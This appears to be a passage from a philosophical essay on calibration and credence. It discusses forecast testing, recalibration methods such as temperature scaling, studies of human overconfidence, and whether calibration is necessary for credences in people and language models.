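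Another option is to assume that the order of wet and dry days makes no difference to the probability of a sequence. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that, under this assumption, a test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes can tell the knowledgeable forecaster from the ignorant one.

A tester can also exploit a forecaster's limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the sequence of outcomes encodes a number followed by its factors. No known method factors large numbers quickly, and a forecaster who can't factor them won't give the right sequences a high probability. Sandroni's ignorant forecaster can therefore pass every test only if he has enormous computing power.

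The most practical option is to compare forecasters. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed testing whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. In the rain example, A says 30% and B says 60% on 40 days, and it rains on 60% of them. On the 60 days when A says 30% and B says 10%, it rains on 10%. B's forecasts match the frequency of rain in both groups, while A's match it in neither. Proper scoring rules also allow comparisons, but Foster and Vohra point out that they can't establish whether a single forecaster is right. A Brier score of 0.21 would be excellent if nobody could do better than the base rate, but it is poor when B can.

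These results concern forecasters who try to pass a test. Foster and Hart suggest that the results might also help explain why election forecasters and skilled amateurs are well calibrated, because calibration is easy to achieve, but they don't claim that such people consciously hedge. In any case, A and B are equally well calibrated, so we couldn't tell from their calibration which of them knows more.

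### Correcting a forecaster from outside

Anyone with the record of the 100 days can recalibrate C's forecasts by replacing each 80% with 60% and each 0% with 10%. This turns his forecasts into B's and lowers his Brier score from 0.172 to 0.15. Foster and Hart prove that the same improvement can be achieved in the long run without the full record, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast.

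Recalibration doesn't help A, because changing her 30% to another figure still gives every day the same forecast. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in forecast verification, make the general point that statistical correction can always supply reliability in principle, but it can't improve resolution.

A forecaster with a very bad score may still have valuable information. Suppose someone sorts the days as B does but swaps the labels, saying 10% on the 40 days that are mostly wet and 60% on the 60 days that are mostly dry. His Brier score is 0.40, almost twice as bad as A's. His resolution is still 0.06, and once we swap the labels back, his forecasts are as good as B's.

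The signal doesn't have to be a probability in the first place. A method called Platt scaling takes any numerical score s and fits the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

to past scores and outcomes by choosing the scale a and the shift b. If s is relative humidity, a is 0.1 and b is −8, this is the toy rain formula. A humidity gauge can therefore carry the information that gives a forecast its resolution, though the gauge has no more credences than a thermometer. High resolution alone is no better proof of credence than good calibration.

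For neural networks, engineers often use a simpler method called temperature scaling, which adjusts only the temperature T in the softmax formula and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. The usual procedure, according to *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), is to choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labelled examples. If a network choosing between two answers gives a probability of 0.88 to answers that are right only 73% of the time, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers that probability to 0.73. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

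The method became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated. Temperature scaling was the simplest of the remedies the paper compared and often the most effective.

Temperature scaling can't correct every error. Suppose C says 1% instead of 0%. A temperature of 3.4 would correct his 80% to 60%, but it would raise his 1% to 21%, when it rains on only 10% of those days. A temperature of 2.1 would correct the 1% but leave the 80% at 66%. Platt scaling can correct both because it shifts the log-odds as well as scaling them.

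Recalibration also needs enough data. With 24 wet days out of 40, the true chance of rain on such days could easily be 50% or 70%. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that terms calculated from a sample overstate the possible gains from recalibration. In an extreme case, a forecaster might announce a random figure with ten decimal places every day. No figure would recur, so each day would form its own group, with a rain frequency of 0 or 1. His resolution would be 0.21, the highest possible. Correcting his forecasts in hindsight would give him a perfect Brier score, but the corrections would be useless for tomorrow's forecast.

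### Whose calibration is it?

Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that for years predicted its sales with an old statistical model. The model was badly calibrated, but the team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than it predicted. When the company switched to a more accurate, well-calibrated neural network, it lost money until the team adjusted. Before the switch, the model and the team's habit together were roughly calibrated.

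Temperature scaling is a similar case. An engineer chooses the temperature using labelled examples, and changing it leaves the network's inner activity the same. If calibration gave a system credences, the engineer could give the network credences by changing this one number at the output. More plausibly, the network has the same credences, or none, at both settings. Someone who thinks calibration is sufficient for credences could reply that the temperature is part of the system. But then the same network would have credences as part of one system and lack them as part of another, even if no later step in either system used the difference in output.

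Miscalibrated figures are ambiguous for a related reason. When C says 80%, he may have a credence of 0.8 in rain and be overconfident, or he may have a credence of 0.6 and a habit of exaggerating. His record of forecasts would be the same either way, but we could find out by offering him a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if it rains. He should buy it if his credence is 0.8 and refuse if it is 0.6. Similarly, if a network gives 0.88 to answers that are right 73% of the time, we could test whether it then hedges, checks its work and declines to answer as often as would suit a confidence of 0.88 or one of 0.73.

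## Do badly calibrated people show that credence does not need calibration?

Whatever explains C's exaggerated forecasts, nobody would conclude from them that he has no credences at all. The usual argument that credence doesn't require calibration starts from people like him:

1. People have credences.
2. People's credences are often badly calibrated.
3. Therefore, calibration is not necessary for credence.

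Premise 1 is hard to deny in this debate, because philosophers introduced the idea of a credence to describe people. If people have none, it is unclear why anyone would look for them in a language model. Strictly, one badly calibrated person with credences is enough to show that credence does not need calibration. But how often and how badly people are miscalibrated also matters, because it affects how strongly a system's miscalibration counts against its having credences.

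### Quizzes and weather forecasts

In the most common experiment, people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They pick the answer they think more likely and state a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the early research. In one study, 40 members of the US armed forces answered 50 such questions and were substantially overconfident. So were employees of a research institute who answered the same questions, and British students who answered different ones.

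Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research project from the early 1980s, gives typical figures from an updated version of the review. People's average confidence might be 80% when 65% of their answers are right. As their confidence rises from 50% to 100%, the share of right answers might rise only from 50% to 80%, so they would get one in five wrong even when certain. Explaining at length what the confidence figures meant made no difference, and neither did having people first sort the questions into piles by how much they knew about them.

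People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a 1962 study, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave people the personality-test profiles of 200 hospital patients and asked whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. Undergraduates judging the profiles for the first time were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, Oskamp's participants were right 87% of the time, with an average confidence of 83%. To be well calibrated on a hard test, a person has to say 50% or 60% often and 90% rarely, and on an easy test she has to do the reverse. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people shift their confidence in the right direction, but not far enough.

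Weather forecasters are much better calibrated. The US Weather Bureau collected rain and snow forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. In one set of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the average gap between forecast and frequency was only three percentage points. Allan Murphy thought that the forecasters had benefited from years of experience with probabilities. An earlier study of eight forecasters in Salt Lake City found that their probabilities of rain were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this may have been a form of hedging, since the public is quicker to blame forecasters for unexpected rain than for rain that never comes. If so, the forecasters' credences may have been better calibrated than their forecasts.

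People can also be well calibrated about politics. Before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students had no special expertise or practice, yet the reliability diagram for their 1,921 answers was very close to the diagonal. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues later found that the best performers in a large forecasting tournament on world events were also well calibrated.

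It would be strange to say that the weather forecasters had credences and the quiz takers did not. A meteorologist who is well calibrated about rain may be overconfident on a quiz about magazine circulation, but she still has credences about both.

### Unfair questions and noisy reports

Some psychologists have argued that the quizzes exaggerate people's miscalibration. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting blamed the way researchers choose the questions, and Peter Juslin and others later developed this criticism. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by picking the more famous one. If the more famous city is larger in 80% of all pairs, she should be 80% confident. But a quiz writer may prefer surprising pairs, so that the more famous city is larger in only 60% of the pairs on the quiz. She will then look overconfident, although her confidence is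 right for the cities she is likely to encounter.

Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing questions at random from a natural set. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, did so with the 190 possible pairs of the 20 largest US cities. He recruited 200 US residents and asked each of them about 20 pairs, such as Denver and Phoenix (Phoenix is larger). Their average confidence was 79.8% and 68.0% of their answers were right, so random selection did not remove the overconfidence. Dorst then separated the questions that people had mostly got right from the others:

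| Questions | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Easy (more than 75% of answers right) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard (less than 75% of answers right) | 75.1% | 45.2% |

Even if Gigerenzer and his colleagues are right about other quizzes, people are still miscalibrated on the questions those quizzes contain. Their criticism would help someone who thinks credence requires calibration only on the sort of questions a person usually faces. But on that weaker view, a system's poor calibration on a test would be weak evidence about whether it has credences unless we also knew that it usually faces questions like those on the test.

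A different criticism is that people's credences are well calibrated but their reports are noisy. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error in the reports can make people look overconfident. For example, suppose that someone answers 600 questions. She has a credence of 0.6 in 200 of her answers, 0.7 in another 200 and 0.8 in the rest, and she is perfectly calibrated. When she reports her confidence, she gives the correct figure half the time, a figure 10 points too high a quarter of the time, and one 10 points too low a quarter of the time. On average, her results will be:

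| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 80% | 150 | 115 | 77% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 60% | 150 | 95 | 63% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

She looks overconfident when she says 90%, because her credence in all those cases was 0.8 and she happened to overstate it. She looks underconfident when she says 50%, because in those cases she happened to understate her credence.

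This kind of error doesn't affect the averages, because it goes up as often as down. Her average reported confidence is 70%, and 70% of her answers are right. But at the ends of the scale, errors can go only one way. If she guesses blindly on 100 questions and reports 50%, the bottom of the scale, for half of them and 60% for the other half, her average confidence is 55%, although she will get only about 50 right. So noise can also explain some overconfidence in the averages on very hard tests.

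Noise in people's reports probably doesn't explain all of their miscalibration. Budescu and Wallsten returned to the question in 1997, and Dorst takes their results to suggest that reporting errors cannot account for the miscalibration observed. According to Perceptronics, warning people about overconfidence doesn't help, but asking them why their chosen answer might be wrong lowers their confidence and seems to increase the share of answers they get right. If the errors arose only when people turned their credences into numbers, thinking again about the question should not reduce them. More likely, people's credences are too high because they tend to overlook the evidence against their answers.

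But better figures do not always reflect better-calibrated credences. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 questions to eight academics who studied confidence, 15 people who had been extensively trained in assessing probabilities a year earlier, and 12 people with no training. The academics knew about overconfidence, and their average confidence was slightly lower than their share of right answers. Yet their reliability diagrams were as flat as those of the untrained people, so they were no better at telling the answers they knew from the ones they didn't. The academics had apparently adjusted their figures much as an engineer recalibrates a network, and Perceptronics treats this as a technical correction.

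### Rational people who are badly calibrated

Psychologists have usually concluded from these studies that people are irrational, in the sense that they are more confident than their evidence warrants. Dorst argues that this inference from miscalibration to irrationality is often unsound. If it were sound for every overconfident system, it might threaten premise 2 indirectly. Someone could say that a credence has to respond to evidence, and that badly miscalibrated figures show a failure to respond and so don't express credences.

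Dorst asks us to consider all the answers in which a man named Calvin is 80% confident, and to distinguish three quantities: Calvin's confidence, the share of those answers that are right, and the average confidence that his evidence warrants, or his rational confidence. Calvin is irrationally confident if his confidence is higher than his rational confidence. A calibration test, however, compares his confidence with the share of right answers, so it supports a verdict about his rationality only where that share is a good guide to his rational confidence. Dorst says he knows of no study of overconfidence that treats rational confidence as a separate variable, so none he knows of establishes that the share of right answers is a good guide.

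In some cases, reasonable credences are clearly not calibrated. Suppose an urn contains 100 coins, of which 60 have heads on both sides and 40 have tails on both sides. Someone will draw one coin at random and toss it ten times. For each toss, you should be 60% confident that it will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so either 100% or 0% of these ten claims will be true. You therefore know in advance that you will be miscalibrated on them.

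Your expected number of heads is still six, as the laws of probability require:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

But this is an average over two possibilities, neither of which is close to six. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, prove a more general result. If a coherent person doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes, and the order of the events makes no difference to their probabilities, she expects to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a well-known theorem about people who do learn the outcomes.

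Reasonable people can also be badly calibrated in ordinary cases. Dorst imagines Georgie, whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook. Many of her confident answers are wrong, but she was reasonable to trust the book.

Dorst argues that the share of right answers is a good guide to Calvin's rational confidence only if two conditions hold. The first, deference, is that if you learned that Calvin's rational confidence in these answers was, say, 70%, you should be 70% confident in each of them too. This is reasonable if he knows everything you know about the quiz, and more. Deference fails in Georgie's case because we know something about her textbook that she doesn't. The second condition, independence, is that once you know Calvin's rational confidence, learning that some of his answers are right shouldn't change your confidence in the others. It fails in the urn case because one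 toss settles all the rest.

When both conditions hold, calibration is good evidence about rationality. Suppose Calvin gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, and you think his rational confidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. Then there is a 37.5% probability that it is below 75%, which would make him substantially overconfident. If you learn that only 35 of the 50 answers were right, this probability should rise to 78%.

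But researchers also learn how well people did on the whole quiz, and Dorst thinks this typically undermines Deference. In an extreme case, if you learn that Calvin got every question wrong, you should have no confidence in his 80% answers, however rational he was. More realistically, suppose his overall score is disappointing enough that you would expect only 70% of these answers to be right even if his rational confidence were 80%. Finding that 70% are right should then lower the probability that he is substantially too confident from 37.5% to 22%, although the same finding would be evidence against his rationality if you didn't know his overall score.

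### Simulating a rational quiz-taker

Dorst uses a simulation to estimate how miscalibrated rational people should be. A computer tosses coins whose chances of heads range from 50% to 100%. An imaginary person, Bianca, knows each coin's exact chance, guesses heads every time and gives that chance as her confidence, so she is perfectly rational. She is perfectly calibrated over all the rounds, but she still shows a hard-easy effect. Her average confidence is 72.7% in rounds where 60% of her guesses are right and 77% in rounds where 90% are right. Bad rounds are due partly to coins with lower chances of heads and partly to bad luck, and she can't foresee the luck.

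This could explain part of the effect in real quizzes. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the effect results only from sorting questions after people have answered them. They made one test of 50 hard questions and another of 50 easy ones, gave them to new groups of people, and found the same pattern. But they chose the questions using the results of earlier tests, so they knew in advance which ones people would often get wrong, while the people taking the tests did not.

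Dorst compared his simulations with people's answers to his city questions. People's reliability diagrams were flatter than Bianca's, so people were not perfectly rational, but they were closer to it than a comparison with the diagonal would suggest. The simulation fitted much better when Bianca's confidence varied randomly around the rational figure with a standard deviation of 30 points. But it almost never produced scores as low as people's on the hard questions. Only 183 of 8 million simulated rounds had 51.5% or fewer right answers, whereas people in his study got 45.2% right.

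He then tried a model in which Bianca's evidence is sometimes misleading, because in some rounds the coins land heads more or less often than their markings indicate. People might similarly have a mistaken picture of US geography that affects many of their answers at once. This model fitted the data well, with less random variation in confidence. Dorst says he decided to apply it only after seeing the results, and he offers the whole exercise as a proof of concept.

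The results show that people's miscalibration is compatible with approximate rationality, but only of a quite weak kind. A standard deviation of 30 points is large on a scale that runs only from 50% to 100%. Most people would not call someone a careful judge if their confidence was right on average but often 30 points off in particular cases. If the deviation comes from random variation in people's confidence, they often respond badly to their evidence, but if it comes from misleading evidence, they may respond to that evidence well.

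Researchers still disagree about how irrational people are, partly because they use "overconfidence" for several things. Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three of them in 2008. Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did. Overplacement is exaggerating how much better you did than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. A two-choice quiz can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of each answer will also expect too high a score.

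To study overprecision, researchers often ask for a range that a person is 90% confident contains some quantity, such as the length of the Amazon. People's ranges miss the true value as much as half the time, and some researchers consider this better evidence of overconfidence than the quizzes. Dorst replies that a 90% range of 1,000 to 5,000 miles amounts to being 95% confident that the river is at least 1,000 miles long and 95% confident that it is at most 5,000. His simulations suggest that on hard tests no more than 75% of such claims will be true. If the two claims were independent, the range would miss at least

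1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 44%

of the time. They are not independent, since at least one of them must be true, and this makes the expected rate of misses even higher.

The claim that calibration is necessary for credence is doubtful whichever side of this dispute is right. If people are irrationally confident, they have miscalibrated credences because they handle evidence badly. If Dorst is right, even people who handle evidence well can have miscalibrated credences. His urn example refutes the claim without relying on psychological findings, because a rational person should have a credence of 0.6 in heads on each toss.

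### What overconfidence shows about a language model

Post-training often leaves language models overconfident, and critics sometimes infer that the models have no real degrees of confidence. But most people who take quizzes are overconfident too, and the same inference would show that they have no degrees of confidence either. A critic could reply that we have other reasons to attribute credences to people, such as how they bet, hedge and plan, and that we lack these reasons for models. That may be so, but then the main evidence against the models is the missing behaviour, and their overconfidence adds little.

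The human studies also suggest that good calibration adds little evidence for credences. In the earlier example, someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that a model has credences, and thinks it would be well calibrated with probability 0.6 if it had them and 0.3 if it didn't. Finding that it is badly calibrated lowers her probability that it has credences to 0.125. Suppose she concludes from the quizzes that beings with credences are calibrated less often than she thought, and reduces the 0.6 to 0.35. Bad calibration now lowers her probability only to 0.19, but good calibration raises it only to 0.23, rather than 0.33. Evidence that people are badly calibrated therefore weakens both the argument from calibration to credences and the argument from miscalibration to their absence. She could resist this if she had some reason to think that a model's credences, unlike a person's, would usually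 be calibrated.

### Confidence that still tracks accuracy

Miscalibrated people still tend to be more confident where they are more often right. Across 16 of their own experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between people's average confidence, which ranged from 65% to 86%, and their share of right answers, which ranged from 43% to 92%. Within a typical quiz, too, people are right more often when they are more confident. So someone might accept that credence doesn't require calibration but insist that it requires minimal tracking, meaning that a person's confidence must tend to be higher where she is more often right.

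People sometimes fail even this test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether small drawings were by European or Asian children, and whether stocks would rise or fall over the next three weeks, based on charts of past prices. People got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks right, and their confident answers were no more reliable than their hesitant ones. Perhaps they had a credence of about 0.5 in every answer and gave higher figures more or less at random. But they may just as well have become confident because they saw patterns in the drawings that weren't there, in which case they had credences that were unrelated to whether their answers were right.

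A similar experiment suggests that such failures are limited to particular subjects. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed people ten samples of handwriting and asked whether a European or an American had written each one. People who had first studied ten labelled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than people who had studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right. A little useful evidence made people's confidence track the truth better. If credences must track the truth to some minimum degree, it therefore seems more reasonable to apply that requirement to a person's credences as a whole than to her credences about each subject.

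Even then, accuracy may be the wrong thing to require. Dorst describes Rajat, who is confident that he has hands, that he is healthy and that he will soon have lunch. All of this is false because, unknown to him, he is a brain in a vat. His confidence tracks almost nothing about his surroundings, but it responds to his evidence exactly as it should, and it would be odd to deny that he is confident. Like the people in the handwriting experiment, he changes his confidence appropriately in response to evidence. Where the evidence is good, this makes confident answers right more often than hesitant ones.

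An overconfident model can pass this test as easily as a person can. If the answers it rates 90% likely to be right are right 70% of the time, and those it rates 60% likely are right 55% of the time, it is badly calibrated in much the same way as people taking a hard quiz. The case against the model having credences would be stronger if its figures had no relation to accuracy even on subjects that its training data cover well, or if they stayed the same when a user gave it strong new evidence.

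## Is calibration part of what a credence is, or a standard for judging it?

An overconfident quiz-taker has credences, but something seems to be wrong with them, much as something is wrong with a false belief. In 1983 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen based an argument on this comparison, in which calibration is to credence as truth is to belief. Calibration is then a goal that credences can miss, or a "good-making feature" of a person's credences, a phrase that Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, takes from the philosopher Michael Caie. Someone might go further and say that a state that is too badly calibrated isn't a credence at all.

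### From calibration to the laws of probability

Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is irrational whatever the weather does, because there is no possible situation in which both beliefs are true. Van Fraassen applied the same idea to credences. Suppose that someone will toss a coin 1,000 times, and that Ned has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.5 in tails on each toss. He will be calibrated only if the coin lands heads 700 times and tails 500 times, which is impossible. The general argument is:

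1. A rational person doesn't have credences that could not possibly be calibrated.
2. Credences that break the laws of probability could not possibly be calibrated.
3. Therefore, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability.

Van Fraassen and, in 1988, Abner Shimony proved versions of premise 2. Their proofs need an exact definition of calibration for a single proposition A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in terms of the propositions that are relevantly similar to A:

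Freq(A) = (number of true propositions similar to A) / (number of propositions similar to A)

A credence in A is actually calibrated if it equals Freq(A). If the coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses, a credence of 0.6 in heads on the first toss is actually calibrated. These frequencies obey the laws of probability under suitable conditions on similarity. For example, the frequencies of heads and tails sum to 1.

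Actual calibration is slightly too strict for the argument, because Freq(A) is always a ratio of whole numbers. No such ratio equals 1/√2 (about 0.7071), so the argument would imply that it is irrational to have that credence. One solution is to use hypothetical calibration instead, which compares a credence with the frequency we would approach with more and more propositions like A. In an endless series of tosses, the frequency of heads can approach 1/√2. Another solution is to require only that credences could come as close to actual calibration as we like. For example, 7,071 heads in 10,000 tosses is a frequency of 0.7071, which is very close to 1/√2.

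### Which propositions are similar?

Both kinds of calibration depend on a reference class, the set of propositions that count as similar to the one in question. In the earlier rain example, forecaster B gave a 60% chance of rain on 40 days and it rained on 24 of them. Suppose it rained on 18 of the 20 days with a westerly wind and on 6 of the 20 days with an easterly wind. B is calibrated if all 40 forecasts are in one class. If wind direction matters to similarity, the forecasts fall into two classes and she is calibrated in neither, because the frequencies of rain are 90% and 30%.

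The only uncontroversial rule is that a person must give similar propositions the same credence, and B's forecasts follow it on both groupings. We could even treat each proposition as similar only to itself. Every frequency would then be 0 or 1, so only someone with credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood would be calibrated. Calibration would then require knowing everything, and would no longer be a distinct goal for credences.

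Van Fraassen and Shimony treat the grouping as part of the person's state of mind and don't claim that only one grouping is correct. For van Fraassen, her credences and the form of the propositions determine it. This is a good reply where the laws of probability are concerned, because the argument for them requires the grouping to meet certain conditions but not to be the only correct one. However, it makes calibration a less demanding standard. If B's own grouping ignores the wind, she can't be miscalibrated for ignoring it, even though she would forecast better if she took it into account.

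The conditions are controversial, partly because they assume that a person has opinions about propositions of certain forms. A long series of coin tosses supplies such propositions, but a person may also have an opinion about whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and it isn't obvious which other propositions are similar to that one. A defender can add imagined propositions to the set, as the version that requires only closeness to calibration already does. The defender must then explain what makes an imaginary moon relevantly similar to Europa.

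Hypothetical calibration also has the problem that a limiting frequency depends on the order of the cases. Suppose an endless series of tosses contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. If we list two heads for every tail, the frequency of heads approaches 2/3, but if we list the same tosses so that heads and tails alternate, it approaches 1/2. So "the frequency that would emerge" may not be a single number. A defender can avoid this by using closeness to actual calibration instead, since that involves only finite sets.

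### Calibration against accuracy

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that calibration is the wrong goal because, as mentioned earlier, a credence can move closer to the truth while becoming less calibrated. Suppose that the first of the 1,000 tosses lands heads and all the others land tails. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is then perfectly calibrated. A credence of 0.993 is badly calibrated, although it is much closer to the truth, since that toss did land heads.

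A defender can reply that this argument assumes what it is meant to show. Perhaps beliefs aim at truth and credences aim at matching frequencies, in which case there is nothing wrong with preferring 0.001. But this reply has an unwelcome consequence. If credences aimed only at calibration, B, who knows more about the weather, would be no closer to the goal than A, who just forecasts the base rate.

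The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out in 1985 that aiming for calibration over a short run can give a forecaster a reason to ignore her evidence. Suppose a forecaster has given a 50% chance of rain on nine days, four of them wet, and today she is 90% confident of rain. If she says 50% and it rains, five of her ten 50% days will have been wet, so her forecasts will be perfectly calibrated. If she says 90% for the first time and it rains, it will have rained on 100% of her 90% days, and her 50% days will still be slightly off. She will be better calibrated if she says 50%, even though she thinks rain is much more likely than that.

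The best reply is that Seidenfeld's point concerns announcements. A person can't lower her credence in rain just to improve her record. But the case still counts against calibration as the goal of credence, because her evidence supports a credence of 0.9 and 0.5 would probably make her better calibrated. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem.

Joyce's own argument for the laws of probability uses accuracy, the closeness of a credence to 1 if the proposition is true and to 0 if it is false. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails on a single toss. Her squared distances from the truth add up to 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.65 if it lands tails. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, the totals would be 0.405 and 0.605, so she would be more accurate however the coin landed. Joyce proved, without using a reference class, that for any credences that violate the laws of probability,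 there are others that are more accurate in every possible situation.

In 2008 Alan Hajek raised a logical difficulty for both kinds of argument. Each starts from a theorem that people whose credences break the laws of probability suffer from some defect. It doesn't follow that they should obey the laws, because people who obey them may suffer from an equally serious defect. In the case of calibration, the reply is that all credences that obey the laws, and only those, could be calibrated or come as close to it as we like.

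However, it is still unclear whether premise 1 is true. Suppose you can have £99 for certain or take a gamble that pays either £0 or £100. Taking the £99 rules out the best outcome, £100, but it isn't irrational. Likewise, it may be reasonable to give up the possibility of perfect calibration to avoid the risk of being very badly calibrated.

The defender could answer this by borrowing Joyce's method. Let f be the share of tosses that land heads, so that 1 − f land tails. Ned's total squared distance from the frequencies is

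(0.7 − f)² + (0.5 − (1 − f))² = 2 × (0.6 − f)² + 0.02,

which is exactly 0.02 more than it would be if his credences were 0.6 and 0.4. He is therefore further from calibration than he needs to be however the coin lands, and he gets nothing in return. The same reasoning extends to other incoherent credences, as long as the frequencies always obey the laws of probability.

Even if this repair succeeds, the argument shows only that rational credences are coherent. The forecaster in the desert is coherent but badly calibrated, and she still meets the argument's requirement because she would have been calibrated in a wetter place.

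### A forecaster who is certain that she is calibrated

There is a tighter connection between coherence and calibration for people who learn the outcomes as they go. As Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved, a coherent forecaster of this kind expects to be well calibrated. The theorem has three conditions:

- Before she starts, she has coherent credences about every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Statisticians call these her prior.
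- When she makes a forecast, she knows the outcomes on all earlier days, and she states the probability of rain that her prior gives in the light of them.
- The sequence of days is endless.

Her prior then gives probability 1 to her being calibrated in the long run. To see why, consider the days on which she says 30%. If it rains, her forecast was 0.7 too low, and if it stays dry, it was 0.3 too high. By her own lights, the expected error is

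0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

So she expects her errors to nearly cancel. After 10,000 forecasts of 30%, she expects the frequency of rain to be within about half a percentage point of 30%.

This reasoning holds even if she doesn't treat the days as independent. The urn example, where all ten tosses land the same way, is no longer a problem if she sees each toss before forecasting the next. She says 60% for the first and then 100% or 0% for the other nine, and those nine forecasts are all right.

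A coherent forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated doesn't make her calibrated, because it comes from her own prior. Imagine two forecasters in a city where it rains on 40% of days. One is certain that each day has a 90% chance of rain, independently of the others, and the other is certain that the chance is 10%. Both are coherent and see the weather every day, but no run of weather will change their forecasts, because each is already certain of the chance. Both are wrong to be sure that they will turn out to be calibrated.

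A more open-minded forecaster, who starts by regarding every possible chance of rain as equally likely, does better. After n days, w of them wet, her credence in rain the next day is (w + 1)/(n + 2). If 40 of the first 100 days are wet, her credence is 41/102, or about 40%. She becomes calibrated because her prior allowed for the kind of weather the city has.

Oakes (1985) showed that there are no self-calibrating priors, which would keep their holder calibrated whatever happened. Belot also showed that, for any fixed forecasting rule, the weather sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a small set in a certain topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding a stretch of days to the weather record, and one of them wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated. He can always succeed. On each turn he picks the weather as Nature did to defeat a fixed rule, and continues until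 those days outweigh all the earlier ones.

Belot asks whether it is rational for a forecaster to be certain that she is calibrated, a question Dawid had already raised. Belot's result gives some reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that she is likely to be miscalibrated. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at a half form a small set in the same sense, but a fair coin is certain to produce one of them.

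Dawid thought that his theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". If someone's 30% forecasts have been right only 20% of the time for years, she ought to wonder whether her future forecasts will be miscalibrated too. But if she is coherent, she must assign probability 0 to being miscalibrated in the long run. Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration gives us no reason to prefer one coherent set of opinions to another, because everyone who is coherent and sees the outcomes is certain that her own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

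Dawid's theorem fits the comparison with belief quite well. To believe something is to take it to be true, even though it may be false. Similarly, someone with coherent credences takes them to be calibrated, but they may not be.

### Failing a standard and not being subject to it

Calibration is a standard for judging credences, much as telling the right time is a standard for judging clocks. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, but it is still a clock. A stone isn't a bad clock, because nobody can fault it for not telling the time. If calibration were a condition for being a credence, "miscalibrated credence" would be a contradiction in terms. Van Fraassen's argument would also make little sense, since its conclusion is that people with incoherent credences are irrational, which assumes that people can have incoherent credences.

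Even if calibration is a standard for judging credences, a state might have to meet it to some minimal degree to be a credence, just as a device whose hands have always moved at random may not be a clock. Whether this is true depends on what a credence is.

Eriksson and Hajek's view that credence is a primitive notion gives the least support to the requirement that credences be at least minimally calibrated, because it offers no definition of credence from which to derive one. People who hold this view can accept that rational credences are coherent, and even that credences ought to be calibrated, but these are claims about good credences. They can still count miscalibration as evidence that a system lacks credences if they have found that things with credences are usually calibrated.

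Functionalists define a credence by its causes and effects, and how often a person's answers are right is not among the effects that matter. Suppose we instead set her credence by that frequency, so that if 65% of the answers about which she feels a certain way are right, her credence in each is 0.65. Nobody could then be overconfident, however foolishly they behaved. But someone who pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if her answer is right, because she wants the money, is treating the answer as at least 75% likely. A credence of 0.8 would explain that purchase, but 0.65 would not.

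Functionalism supports a weak necessary condition, that credences generally respond to evidence in the right direction. If a state stayed the same when a person saw dark clouds, heard a forecast of storms and felt the first drops, it would be hard to regard it as her credence in rain, whatever effects it had on her behaviour. Even a deceived brain in a vat can satisfy this condition. Dretske's account is stricter. If a belief is a structure that learning has given the role of carrying information, the structure must have carried that information in the past, though it may fail to do so now.

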